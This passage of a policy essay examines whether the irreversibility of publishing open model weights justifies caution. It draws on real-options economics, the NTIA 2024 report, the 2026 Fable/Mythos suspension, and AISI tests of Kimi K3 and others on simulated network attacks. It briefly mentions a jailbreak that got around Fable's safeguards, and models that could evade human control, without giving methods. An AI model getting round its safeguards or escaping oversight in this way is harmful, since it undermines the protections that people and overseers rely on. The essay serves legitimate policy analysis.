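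How often rivals are this close is an empirical question, but the reasoning can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers each expect the other to publish, both may publish at once, and society gets 5 instead of the 9 it could have had if both had waited. This risk is a reason for common rules and helps explain why Amodei wants testing to be global.

Sunstein quotes three conditions from Fisher's later work: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, some prospect of reducing it over time, and at least one option that can't be reversed. The example shows what else has to be true for model weights:

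- The new information has to arrive before the release and be reliable enough to change the decision.
- No equivalent model can become available in the meantime regardless of what the developer does.
- The benefits lost by waiting have to be small compared with the harm avoided. If the first period's benefit were more than 14, immediate release would win even with perfect information.

There also has to be some reason to expect serious harm. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special precautions. Similarly, releasing a harmless model calls for none, even though its weights can't be recalled. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accordingly proposes a tiered approach, in which decisions about openness depend on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. Developers could make more capable models public under the right conditions, but would restrict those that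 pose a credible threat of misuse.

### The objection that withholding is also irreversible

The only loss from waiting considered so far is one period's benefit. Critics argue that keeping models closed can have permanent effects too. Customers build their businesses around a few hosted models, and the revenue pays for the next generation of those models. Any demanding safety rules that governments add may be harder for newcomers to meet than for established firms. By the time everyone agrees that a model would have been safe to release, a few companies may have an irreversible lead.

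David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, has made this objection against Anthropic. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Sacks again accused Amodei of pursuing "regulatory capture". He means that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, eliminating competition from start-ups and open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, calls Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors from obtaining advanced capabilities.

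Environmental economists had already identified this problem. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. Pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But a policy to reduce pollution also has unrecoverable costs, such as the equipment that coal-burning power companies have to install, which is a reason to wait for better information. Sunstein agrees that any choice may lead to irreversible losses, and concludes that the decision depends on how likely and how large they are. Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify caution.

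*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies similar reasoning to open weights. Its mathematical model compares four policies: hosting an AI model, giving selected defenders early access before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions. Each policy carries a one-time penalty for the lasting losses it might cause. For hosting, the penalty covers dangers such as a security breach at the provider, political capture, or a failure that affects many users at once.

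Commey compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Hosting was the best policy in 25.8% of cases when its lasting losses were in the lowest quarter of the range, but in only 12.7% when they were in the highest. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not estimates of how often hosting is best in reality. Still, which policy comes out best can change when an analyst counts permanent losses on both sides.

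Commey also explains why a company's preference is poor evidence about what is best for society. A company that profits from restricting access may restrict it too much, because it isn't harmed when outside defenders go without the model, while one that profits from wide adoption may publish too readily, because other people suffer the misuse. Sacks could therefore be right about Anthropic's incentives but wrong about the risk.

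The main reply to the objection extends Crootof's point that whoever waits can still publish later. A developer that keeps its weights private for a year permanently loses only that year's benefits. A few firms usually become entrenched only if developers withhold many models or a government restricts them by law. Either would take time, and governments could use that time to relax the rules or apply competition law. These remedies may fail, and dominant companies can lobby against them, but there is no equivalent remedy for weights that are already public.

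In the two-period example, the critics' concern is an extra loss from waiting. Waiting is still better than releasing now if that loss is less than 4, and worse if it is more. Hosting the model in the meantime raises this limit to 14 if hosting is as useful as publishing the weights. The objection therefore succeeds if the lasting damage from concentration is large enough, and Commey's figures for such losses are assumptions without supporting data.

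The size of that damage also depends on the rules. Hosted providers would gain the most from a permanent requirement that applied only to open-weight models, and less from testing open and closed models alike and exempting the less capable ones. Amodei proposes something close to the second approach, but it only partly answers Sacks, because companies already at the frontier would still find the tests easiest to pay for. Public funding for the tests would help. So would letting developers publish after a deadline unless testers had found a danger, although a dangerous model might then become public before slow testers had finished.

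## The case that permanent access is normal and useful

Sacks objects to what might follow if AI companies kept their best models closed. Many supporters of open weights start with the simpler objection that people routinely publish things they can't take back. Some go further and value open weights because nobody can take them back.

### Permanence as the normal state of publishing

In early 2024 NTIA asked the public whether the US government should regulate models with widely available weights. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, agreed that nobody can rescind an open model once it is on the open web, but said this was "notably true of all open web content already, even the most harmful." Governments don't normally restrict web pages just for being permanent, so on this view permanence alone is no reason to restrict weights.

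The group still thought permanence mattered. It called the difference between open and hosted models "clearly relevant" to safety and gave recent examples. After people used a Microsoft image generator to make fake sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, Microsoft changed its filters. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, blocked the user behind automated phone calls that imitated President Biden. The developer of an open-weight model could not have taken either step. But these abuses involved closed models, and the group wanted evidence that open ones added substantial risk before the government restricted them.

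GitHub (2024) also conceded, in its comment to NTIA, that developers can't fully determine how people use a model after its release. But it argued that most things on the internet are obscure by default, and that a public model becomes widely available only when platforms and other developers spread it.

Howard (2023) turned the irreversibility argument against regulation in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*. The earlier paper had described the spread of models as "proliferation". Howard objected that people associate this word with nuclear weapons, and that they describe copying other software as installing, deploying or sharing it.

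Howard's main argument starts from the claim that any general-purpose model can do harm, just as any computer can. To guarantee safety, a government would have to restrict the full model to a few companies and let the public use only a limited service. Those companies would use their models to build better ones and pull further ahead. Howard feared that such rules might be "impossible to undo" because the people who gained power from them would defend them. Howard therefore urged governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development.

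Howard also expected criminals and rival states to steal the weights of closed models. If they did, hosting would be less reversible than it looks, because a provider can't switch off a stolen copy. But theft usually gives far fewer people access to a model than publication does, unless the thief publishes the weights.

More than 1,800 people, including Meta's Yann LeCun and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, signed Mozilla's October 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones and called openness "an antidote, not a poison." They acknowledged disagreeing about how developers should release models and did not discuss irreversibility. The following March, Mozilla (2024) joined the Center for Democracy & Technology and others in urging the White House and Congress to use "great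 caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models.

These arguments rebut the view that permanence alone justifies restricting a release, which few people hold. The case for caution also depends on the chance that someone will discover a serious danger after release, and most web pages pose no such danger. The two sides disagree mainly about who should have to produce evidence. The Center for Democracy & Technology wants the government to show a substantial added risk before restricting publication, while Seger and colleagues want developers of highly capable models to assess the risks before publishing.

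### The encryption cases of the 1990s

The US government has tried before to stop people from publishing software it considered dangerous. In the early 1990s it classed encryption programs as munitions, so exporting one required a licence, and posting one on the internet could count as exporting it. Officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence.

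In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. It soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. By the time they closed it in 1996, without charging him, people all over the world had copies.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code (the human-readable text of the program) filled fewer than four printed pages. He sued the government after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the code, his instructions for using it and his academic paper about it. The department later dropped the requirement for the paper.

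Bernstein won in the lower court and again on appeal, by two votes to one, in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The judges held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before publishing. US courts treat prior restraints with deep suspicion. Under these rules, officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy. An application referred to the president could wait indefinitely, and no court could review the final decision.

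The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The majority replied that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. The dissenting judge thought that most people wanted encryption code to keep their messages secret, not to read it.

This precedent is weaker than it looks. As the Center for Democracy & Technology notes, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion later in 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it applied a less demanding test because the rules targeted what the code did. In 2001 a third court accepted that even machine-readable code can be expressive, but upheld an order barring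 a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

Model weights are a harder case than source code because nobody can read them. The Ninth Circuit stressed that people could understand Bernstein's code, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a machine runs. The Center for Democracy & Technology admits that this distinction may prove important. But it also argues that weights may deserve even more protection than encryption code, because they reflect a vast amount of human language and let users produce a wide range of expression.

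The judges in *Bernstein* cited an earlier Supreme Court opinion that allows the government to consider permanence. Under that opinion, it may block a publication that would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. The government had not claimed that Snuffle would cause such damage. This exception is of little use to those who want caution about model weights, because the harms they worry about are uncertain and may appear late.

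The rulings also restrict only the government, so they give a developer that prefers to keep its weights private no reason to publish them.

### What users gain from a permanent copy

A company that builds a product on a hosted model has to adapt whenever the provider changes it. The Center for Democracy & Technology interviewed people who build such products, and they complained that frequent changes to models, interfaces and terms of service made it harder to keep their software stable and honour contracts with clients. If they had paid to fine-tune a hosted model, they couldn't take the result to another provider. With an open-weight model, they could keep the version that worked and move it between hosts or run it themselves.

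Permanent copies also help scientists check one another's work. Suppose a team reports that a model gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others, and a second team tries to repeat the test three years later. If the provider has retired the model, the second team can't run the test. If the provider has changed it, a different result might mean that the first team was wrong or only that the model is different. With a saved copy of the weights, the second team can test the original model and rule out that second explanation.

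The evidence that permanent access improves research is suggestive at best. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites a review of more than 400 papers on the use of AI in medical imaging for COVID-19, in which nearly all the best papers relied on open pretrained models. Better researchers may simply have preferred open models, and the review did not test whether permanence mattered. The group also cites a letter in which more than 300 researchers complained that AI companies had suspended the accounts of people studying their models. Here the benefit of permanent access is clearer, because suspending an account can't stop research on weights the researcher already has.

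Hosted providers could offer some of the same benefits without releasing weights, by promising customers several years' notice before retiring a model or by keeping old versions running for researchers. Such a promise is useful only while the provider can keep it, and in June 2026 a government order left Anthropic unable to maintain access to its newest models.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

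Earlier that year, Anthropic had given a select group of users access to a powerful model called Mythos. It then released Fable, which had the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on June 12 the government issued an export-control directive requiring the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff.

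The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which someone used the jailbreak to find a few minor software flaws that were already public, and it said other available models could find them without one. It also said no tester had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyberattack tasks.

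*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government relented in stages, first letting Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies in late June. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls altogether, and access began returning on July 1, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic promised to give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release, and planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreak severity.

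Customers learned that they could lose a model overnight through no fault of their own and without its provider choosing to withdraw it. Bove described another possible shutdown as a risk to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

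If Fable had been an open-weight model, nobody could have switched off the copies customers were already running. That would have protected their businesses, but also anyone using the model for the attacks officials feared. Anthropic's account suggests the danger was small in this case. If it had been large, being able to disable the model within hours would have been valuable.

A downloaded copy protects a business from its provider's decisions and from orders addressed to the provider, but not from a law that applies to the business itself. A government can forbid companies to use a model they have already downloaded, and most would comply. The ban on Chinese open-weight models that Amodei opposed in July would have worked this way.

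### The industry letter of July 2026

On July 24, three weeks after Fable's return, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. By August 3 more than 270 had signed, according to Microsoft. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions on open models imposed in the name of safety, and thought it reasonable to worry about such restrictions after what had happened to Fable.

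The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the loss of control over copies, but reject prohibition. Much of their case is economic. Open weights let a hospital or a small business adapt an advanced model without paying to train one, and choose a cheaper model for simple tasks. Competition between developers, cloud companies and chipmakers lowers prices. Customers avoid dependence on a single provider and keep what they build. The signatories also warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation abroad.

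Their other reasons concern security. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if everyone relies on a few of them, a single breach can affect many people. With open weights, researchers everywhere can look for faults and develop safeguards.

The signatories depart most clearly from the case for caution in wanting protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Once a harm has been demonstrated, it is too late to change the copies already in circulation. The letter includes no way to deal with a released model that turns out to be dangerous, and no discussion of the mandatory pre-release tests that Amodei wants. Amodei also opposes a ban, so the two sides are closer on prohibition than the dispute over the letter might suggest.

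Many signatories would gain financially from more open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* gives the example of Nvidia, which benefits from every new model that creates demand for its chips. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers that people use to run models. Meta and Mistral have published their own models, and Hugging Face distributes other people's. Start-ups that build on AI, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz that fund them, want cheap models that no supplier can take away.

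Commercial interest doesn't explain every signature. Google and OpenAI signed even though most of their models are closed, and so did non-profit groups such as EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models and would face more price competition if open ones improved. Since both sides have money at stake, knowing who signed is little help in judging the arguments.

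### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

The letter's argument about defence is its most important part for judging irreversibility. Permanent access is a lasting benefit if open weights help defenders more than attackers, but it may do equally lasting damage if they help attackers more.

Supporters have some good evidence from computer security. The Center for Democracy & Technology describes how publishing source code lets outsiders find flaws that the original programmers missed. Defenders may also need a model whose provider can't refuse them. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of an attack on its systems in July 2026, it couldn't get closed commercial models to do the work, so it used open models it could run itself.

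But the comparison with open-source code is imperfect, as the Center for Democracy & Technology itself acknowledges. People running ordinary software usually want security fixes, whereas attackers using an AI model have good reason to refuse a patch. The group concluded that some of the usual assumptions about open source and security may not hold for AI, and called for more research.

The balance also depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn. A software company that uses an AI model to find a flaw in its product can sometimes release a fix within days, although many customers will be slow to install it. In biology the delay could be far longer, as in Amodei's example of a pandemic weapon, so giving attackers and defenders the same model would not give them equal chances.

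GitHub says that states can already build powerful models themselves, but that individuals and smaller groups may not be able to, so open weights could give these attackers capabilities they would otherwise lack. It still opposes restrictions unless there is better evidence of harm, and thinks that wide use of AI helps society learn to cope with its misuse.

Howard would protect the places where an attacker has to turn information into physical harm. If a benchtop DNA printer could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, governments could secure those printers. That would be a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than controlling the world's computers. Such measures would reduce the danger from open and closed models alike, but they would have to be in place before a dangerous open-weight model came out.

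Developers can also help defenders without giving attackers the same access, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos to selected organisations first. This leaves out other defenders, and the selected organisations still depend on the company's servers.

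## The case that only the added risk counts, and the NTIA report of 2024

Somebody who uses an open-weight model to attack a company might have managed the same attack with a hosted model or free software from the internet. In that case, keeping the weights private would not have protected the company. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues published a method for assessing releases based on this idea. The 25 authors included academics from Princeton and Stanford and staff of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and EleutherAI.

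They grant that "open release of model weights is irreversible" but deny that this is enough to settle policy. They argue that a government should first find out how much marginal risk open models create compared with closed models and older technology. If a release adds no risk at the time and never does later, its permanence does no harm.

### Six steps applied to one kind of misuse

The method comes from threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst follows six steps for one kind of misuse at a time. Kapoor and colleagues tried it on vulnerability detection, the automated search for flaws in software.

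1. The analyst names the threat and the attackers. Here, attackers look for flaws they can exploit, and they range from lone hackers to groups working for a state.
2. The analyst asks how much risk exists without open models. Skilled attackers already use automated tools, some of them free. They also have a built-in advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
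3. The analyst lists the existing defences. Companies use several layers of protection so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. They also scan their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. The analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the authors knew of no attackers who had successfully used one for this purpose. Hosting would not clearly have stopped them either, since honest programmers also ask models to find flaws and a provider would struggle to tell the two apart. When the authors showed ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 some code with a known flaw, both found it.
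5. The analyst asks how easily defenders could adapt. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular tool for testing software, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do.
6. The analyst states the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that better models would not sharply tip the balance towards attackers.

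They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

The same steps led to a very different answer for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop users had made such images for years, but open image models fine-tuned for the purpose let people with no skill make them, and the harm was well documented. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was no longer feasible to stop them spreading. They suggested pursuing the people who distribute the images and the specialised models. They noted that people would go on misusing the old models even if future ones had robust safeguards. Irreversibility matters a great deal in this case because releasing the models added risk.

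### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues then picked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked how many of the six steps it covered. Six of the seven were incomplete. The exception was Thiel and colleagues' study of computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. They measured how common such images already were on forums for abuse material (photorealistic ones made up less than 1%), traced most of them to the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion, and reviewed the available defences.

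Two of the incomplete studies had helped to establish the irreversibility argument. Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 paper, which Kapoor and colleagues assessed for its treatment of voice-cloning scams, made little direct comparison between open and closed models. Seger and colleagues had warned in 2023 that open models could help people write malware, but they gave no evidence that such help had contributed to any attack. They also did not compare open models with closed ones that users had tricked into helping.

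Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but can't show on its own that open models add to it. By the same reasoning, such a study can't show that they add little. Casper and colleagues still considered the question unresolved in 2026.

A lack of evidence of misuse is especially hard to interpret for open-weight models. So much of their use is private that an analyst may find nothing at the fourth step even when misuse is happening. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

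### What the comparison can miss

The method has limits that its authors acknowledge. It estimates risk without weighing it against the benefits of release or the cost of withholding a model. Its six steps can be applied only to kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of, so it leaves out "unknown unknowns". This is a serious gap for judging irreversibility, because the argument for caution is largely about dangers that people discover after release.

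The result can also go out of date. The finding on vulnerability detection depended on assumptions about how attackers and defenders would use better models. If one of those assumptions later fails, a new analysis can change decisions about the next release but not about weights already public.

Estimates of added risk also depend on the baseline, the set of existing tools and models against which an analyst measures that risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI companies with older safety-critical industries, which usually ask whether the risk that remains after precautions is acceptable and have a stable baseline to work from. AI companies increasingly ask how much risk they add to a baseline they have chosen, which may be a competitor's model, and they have not agreed on a common one. If each developer compares its model only with the latest rival, a series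 of slightly riskier models could all pass without anyone noticing the build-up of risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about.

Marginal risk can still be the right thing to measure. It is the amount of harm a release is responsible for, while irreversibility affects how sure a developer should be of its estimate of that harm before releasing the weights. In the earlier two-period example, the analyst would replace the harm of 150 with the part that the release added. Waiting for a better estimate could still be worthwhile if that part might turn out to be large.

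OpenAI considered both irreversibility and added risk when it assessed its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives more weight to added harm than the company's earlier assessments did, because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. The researchers compared gpt-oss with open and closed models that were already available.

### NTIA's task and its three conditions

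In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to send him a report with policy recommendations. NTIA, the part of the department that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events. It published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

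The executive order covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such a risk were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The size threshold excluded many smaller models, including those that people were using to make fake sexual images, a use for which Kapoor and colleagues had found considerable marginal risk. NTIA admitted that size was a poor guide to ability. Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 was already outscoring the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on a number of tests.

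Most commenters agreed that NTIA should judge open models by their marginal risks and benefits. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Open-weight models of this class pose more of the risk than closed ones do.
- Models of this class pose more of the risk than smaller AI models and other technology, such as search engines.
- Future open-weight models would add to the risk that already released ones pose.

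Suppose officials worry that a new open-weight model will explain how to make a toxin. The worry fails the first condition if a hosted model gives the same explanation just as readily, the second if anyone can find the explanation with a search engine, and the third if people can already download a model that gives it. NTIA considered the third condition relevant mainly to proposals for restricting weights.

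NTIA wanted the risks of both open and closed models to be managed, and did not mean that developers may publish an unsafe model whenever equally unsafe systems exist. The conditions were intended to keep the government from regulating open models more strictly than other technology with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

### Two uses of irreversibility

NTIA raises irreversibility at several points in its reasoning. In discussing public safety, it says that release "cannot feasibly be reversed". It later gives the difficulty of undoing harm as a reason to look for warning signs in advance. Once a capability appears in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove it entirely from circulation, so restrictions work best before then.

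The difficulty of "un-releasing" weights also narrows the case for restrictions, because a restriction will mostly affect models that nobody has published yet. Under the third condition, officials therefore have to show that those models would be substantially more dangerous than the ones people already have. They can't justify a restriction by pointing to harm from existing models, which would remain available.

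Both uses are sound, but together they create a problem for governments. Every release raises the baseline risk, which makes it harder to show that the next model adds any. A government is supposed to act before a capability becomes public, but the longer it waits for evidence, the fewer capabilities it can still keep private.

### Monitoring now, with the option to restrict later

NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them and preparing to respond, and accepting and promoting openness. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future, and recommended monitoring.

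NTIA opposed immediate restrictions partly because it expected them to slow safety research and drive investment abroad. It also thought they might achieve little if other countries kept publishing similar models, and that a ban would cut off the evidence the government needed to decide. Charlier's work suggests that this last argument is strongest where people can learn only by taking the irreversible step.

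Under the monitoring plan, the government would collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. For every risk, officials would choose one or more indicators, set a threshold for each, and prepare possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as how well AI agents can affect the world outside the computer, or social, such as how easily people can buy a dangerous material. If an indicator reached its threshold, officials would consider stepping in. NTIA wanted officials to have significant evidence before restricting weights, and thought other measures, such as controls on materials or stronger filters for fraudulent email, would often work better.

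An appendix shows how this might work for the risk that a model helps somebody build a weapon. One indicator is the expertise a user would still need, from a specialised doctorate down to the knowledge of an average adult. The other is where the user could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. The suggested response is to do nothing if the user needs both a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, and to restrict access to some models if a hobbyist could build the weapon, even if the materials are heavily regulated. If the user needs a master's degree and legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, officials can choose between restricting models and restricting materials.

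NTIA meant this only as an illustration. It set no real thresholds and conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

NTIA said its plan would preserve the option of restricting some future classes of model. The plan does preserve the government's legal options, but the option to keep any particular model private disappears on the day its developer publishes it. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the authorities left the forest standing while they learned what it was worth. NTIA's plan is like letting logging continue while the authorities study the forest, with the option to protect whatever is left. This may still be the right policy if the timber is valuable and the forest is large. But it preserves less than "keeping the option open" suggests, and how much less depends on which models developers publish in the meantime.

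### Evidence that arrives after release

NTIA acknowledged the main weakness of its approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they learn relatively little about future ones. NTIA wrote that evidence that would justify restrictions "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released."

Evidence from an open-weight model itself comes too late, because the weights cannot be recalled once they are released. A government that insisted on such evidence could never restrict the first model to pose a new danger, only later ones, and by then the capability would be part of the baseline against which added risk is measured.

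NTIA proposed using closed models as an early indicator of what open-weight models would be able to do. The best closed models were usually ahead, and NTIA expected open-weight models to develop similar abilities "within months or years". The government could therefore test closed models, or require audits of them, to learn which abilities to expect. NTIA called the time between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones the "policymaking runway".

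Events in 2026 show that this can work, at least for detecting a capability. AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Officials then had reason to expect that open-weight models would soon be able to do the same.

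On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model and planned to publish its weights by July 27. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model after the launch and before the planned release of the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

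The evidence arrived four days before the planned release. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The two institutes had measured the model's capabilities but had not named a level at which Moonshot should withhold it. Even if Washington had set such a threshold, it would have had little power over a company in Beijing. NTIA had warned that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement between countries.

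The early indicator also works only if closed models stay far enough ahead. AISI put the lead in cyber capability at four to seven months in its summer tests, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure. Officials would have to study the closed model, agree that its abilities were dangerous and find a lawful response within those months. They could do much of this work in advance only if they had already chosen their thresholds.

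NTIA accepted that technical tests can't anticipate all the uses people will find for a model. Closed models are therefore a good early indicator of open models' dangers when testers know what to look for, as with cyberattacks, but a poor indicator of unexpected dangers.

The next warning came on December 1, 2026, when AISI reported that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten its hardest simulated network in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. The network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed against it every time.

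### NTIA's findings on capability two years later

NTIA based its recommendation on what models could do in mid-2024 and expected the evidence to change. Some of its findings no longer hold.

The NTIA report called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. It suggested that AI might only continue the existing trend towards easier hacking tools, and that attackers' biggest near-term gain might be in phishing and other deception. That now understates what open-weight models can do, because Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once somebody has given it initial access. AISI and CAISI add that the simulated network had no active defenders and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that it could break into a well-protected company.

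Closed models were still well ahead in the same assessment. On a test of writing programs that exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, the best closed models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of 41 cases. Kimi K3 did so in none. Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders would have the better tools therefore held in July only for defenders with access to those closed models.

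NTIA's clearest statement about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons was that no current model, open or closed, helped people more than the internet did. For biological information, this is no longer true. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. SecureBio, which works to prevent biological threats, finds that the best models now surpass its human-expert baselines.

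*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which novices attempted the main steps of producing a virus from genetic material. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, those with models did better at growing cells (80% versus 63%) but not at the other tasks. There were too few successes to rule out that the models more than doubled the chance of success, or that they cut it sharply, and the trial tested only models from 2025.

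*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same pattern across the wider evidence. Models help a lot with information and substantially with design, but their help with the whole process of making a weapon is low and uncertain. This supports another of NTIA's points, that information may not be the hardest part, because people also need equipment and practical skill.

The studies of novices compare AI with the internet, so they bear on NTIA's second condition. Whether open models add more risk than closed ones is a separate question, which refusal rates partly answer. Of the 52 models in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious refused almost all requests about dangerous biology. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half, even with its safeguards intact. An open-weight model is therefore likely to give a malicious novice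 more help than an equally capable hosted model with strong safeguards.

NTIA also left out almost all discussion of models that evade human control, though the executive order had asked about them. It explained in an endnote that it could not usefully discuss the risk in depth because AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour. By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they completed more than 40%, and in July 2026 Kimi K3 worked through a 20-hour attack without human help. Any government that repeated NTIA's exercise today would have to assess what such agents could do when they run on weights that nobody can recall.

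## What developers have said about irreversibility when releasing weights

After NTIA recommended against immediate restrictions in 2024, American developers continued to decide for themselves which models were safe to publish. Google discussed irreversibility when it released weights in early 2024, as did OpenAI in 2025. Meta did not mention it in its reasons for releasing Llama 2 or in its account of how it tested Llama 3.1.

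Acknowledging that a release is permanent takes no effort. Testing what other people could turn the model into is a better sign that a developer takes the point seriously, since the developer can't correct a mistake later.

### Llama 2 and Mixtral

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, a few months after the original LLaMA leaked. The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes how more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tried to get harmful answers out of the model before its release. Meta retrained the model on what they found and repeated the exercise over several months. For the version with 7 billion weights, the average number of harmful answers each tester got per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

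Meta also tested whether the model could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It called the findings "marginal" and said it had dealt with them. These exercises measured how hard it was to get harmful answers by prompting the model, but someone with the weights could also retrain it.

Meta acknowledged that not everyone who uses AI has good intentions. It argued that openness would let more people work on safety, spread expertise beyond the big companies and spare small firms the cost of training a model. Meta did not mention in its release strategy that the release was permanent. It promised to address remaining faults through updated versions, which help only users who install them.

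Mistral explained itself even less when it released Mixtral 8x7B that December. It posted a BitTorrent link on social media and published a blog post about the model three days later. In the post, Mistral reported some measurements of truthfulness and bias, and warned that Mixtral would follow any instructions unless a developer prompted it not to. It did not discuss irreversibility, although nobody could shut down distribution over BitTorrent. According to *Beyond the Binary*, by July 2025 the company had still published only a framework for moderating users' input and no further tests of what its models could do.

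### Google's Gemma report

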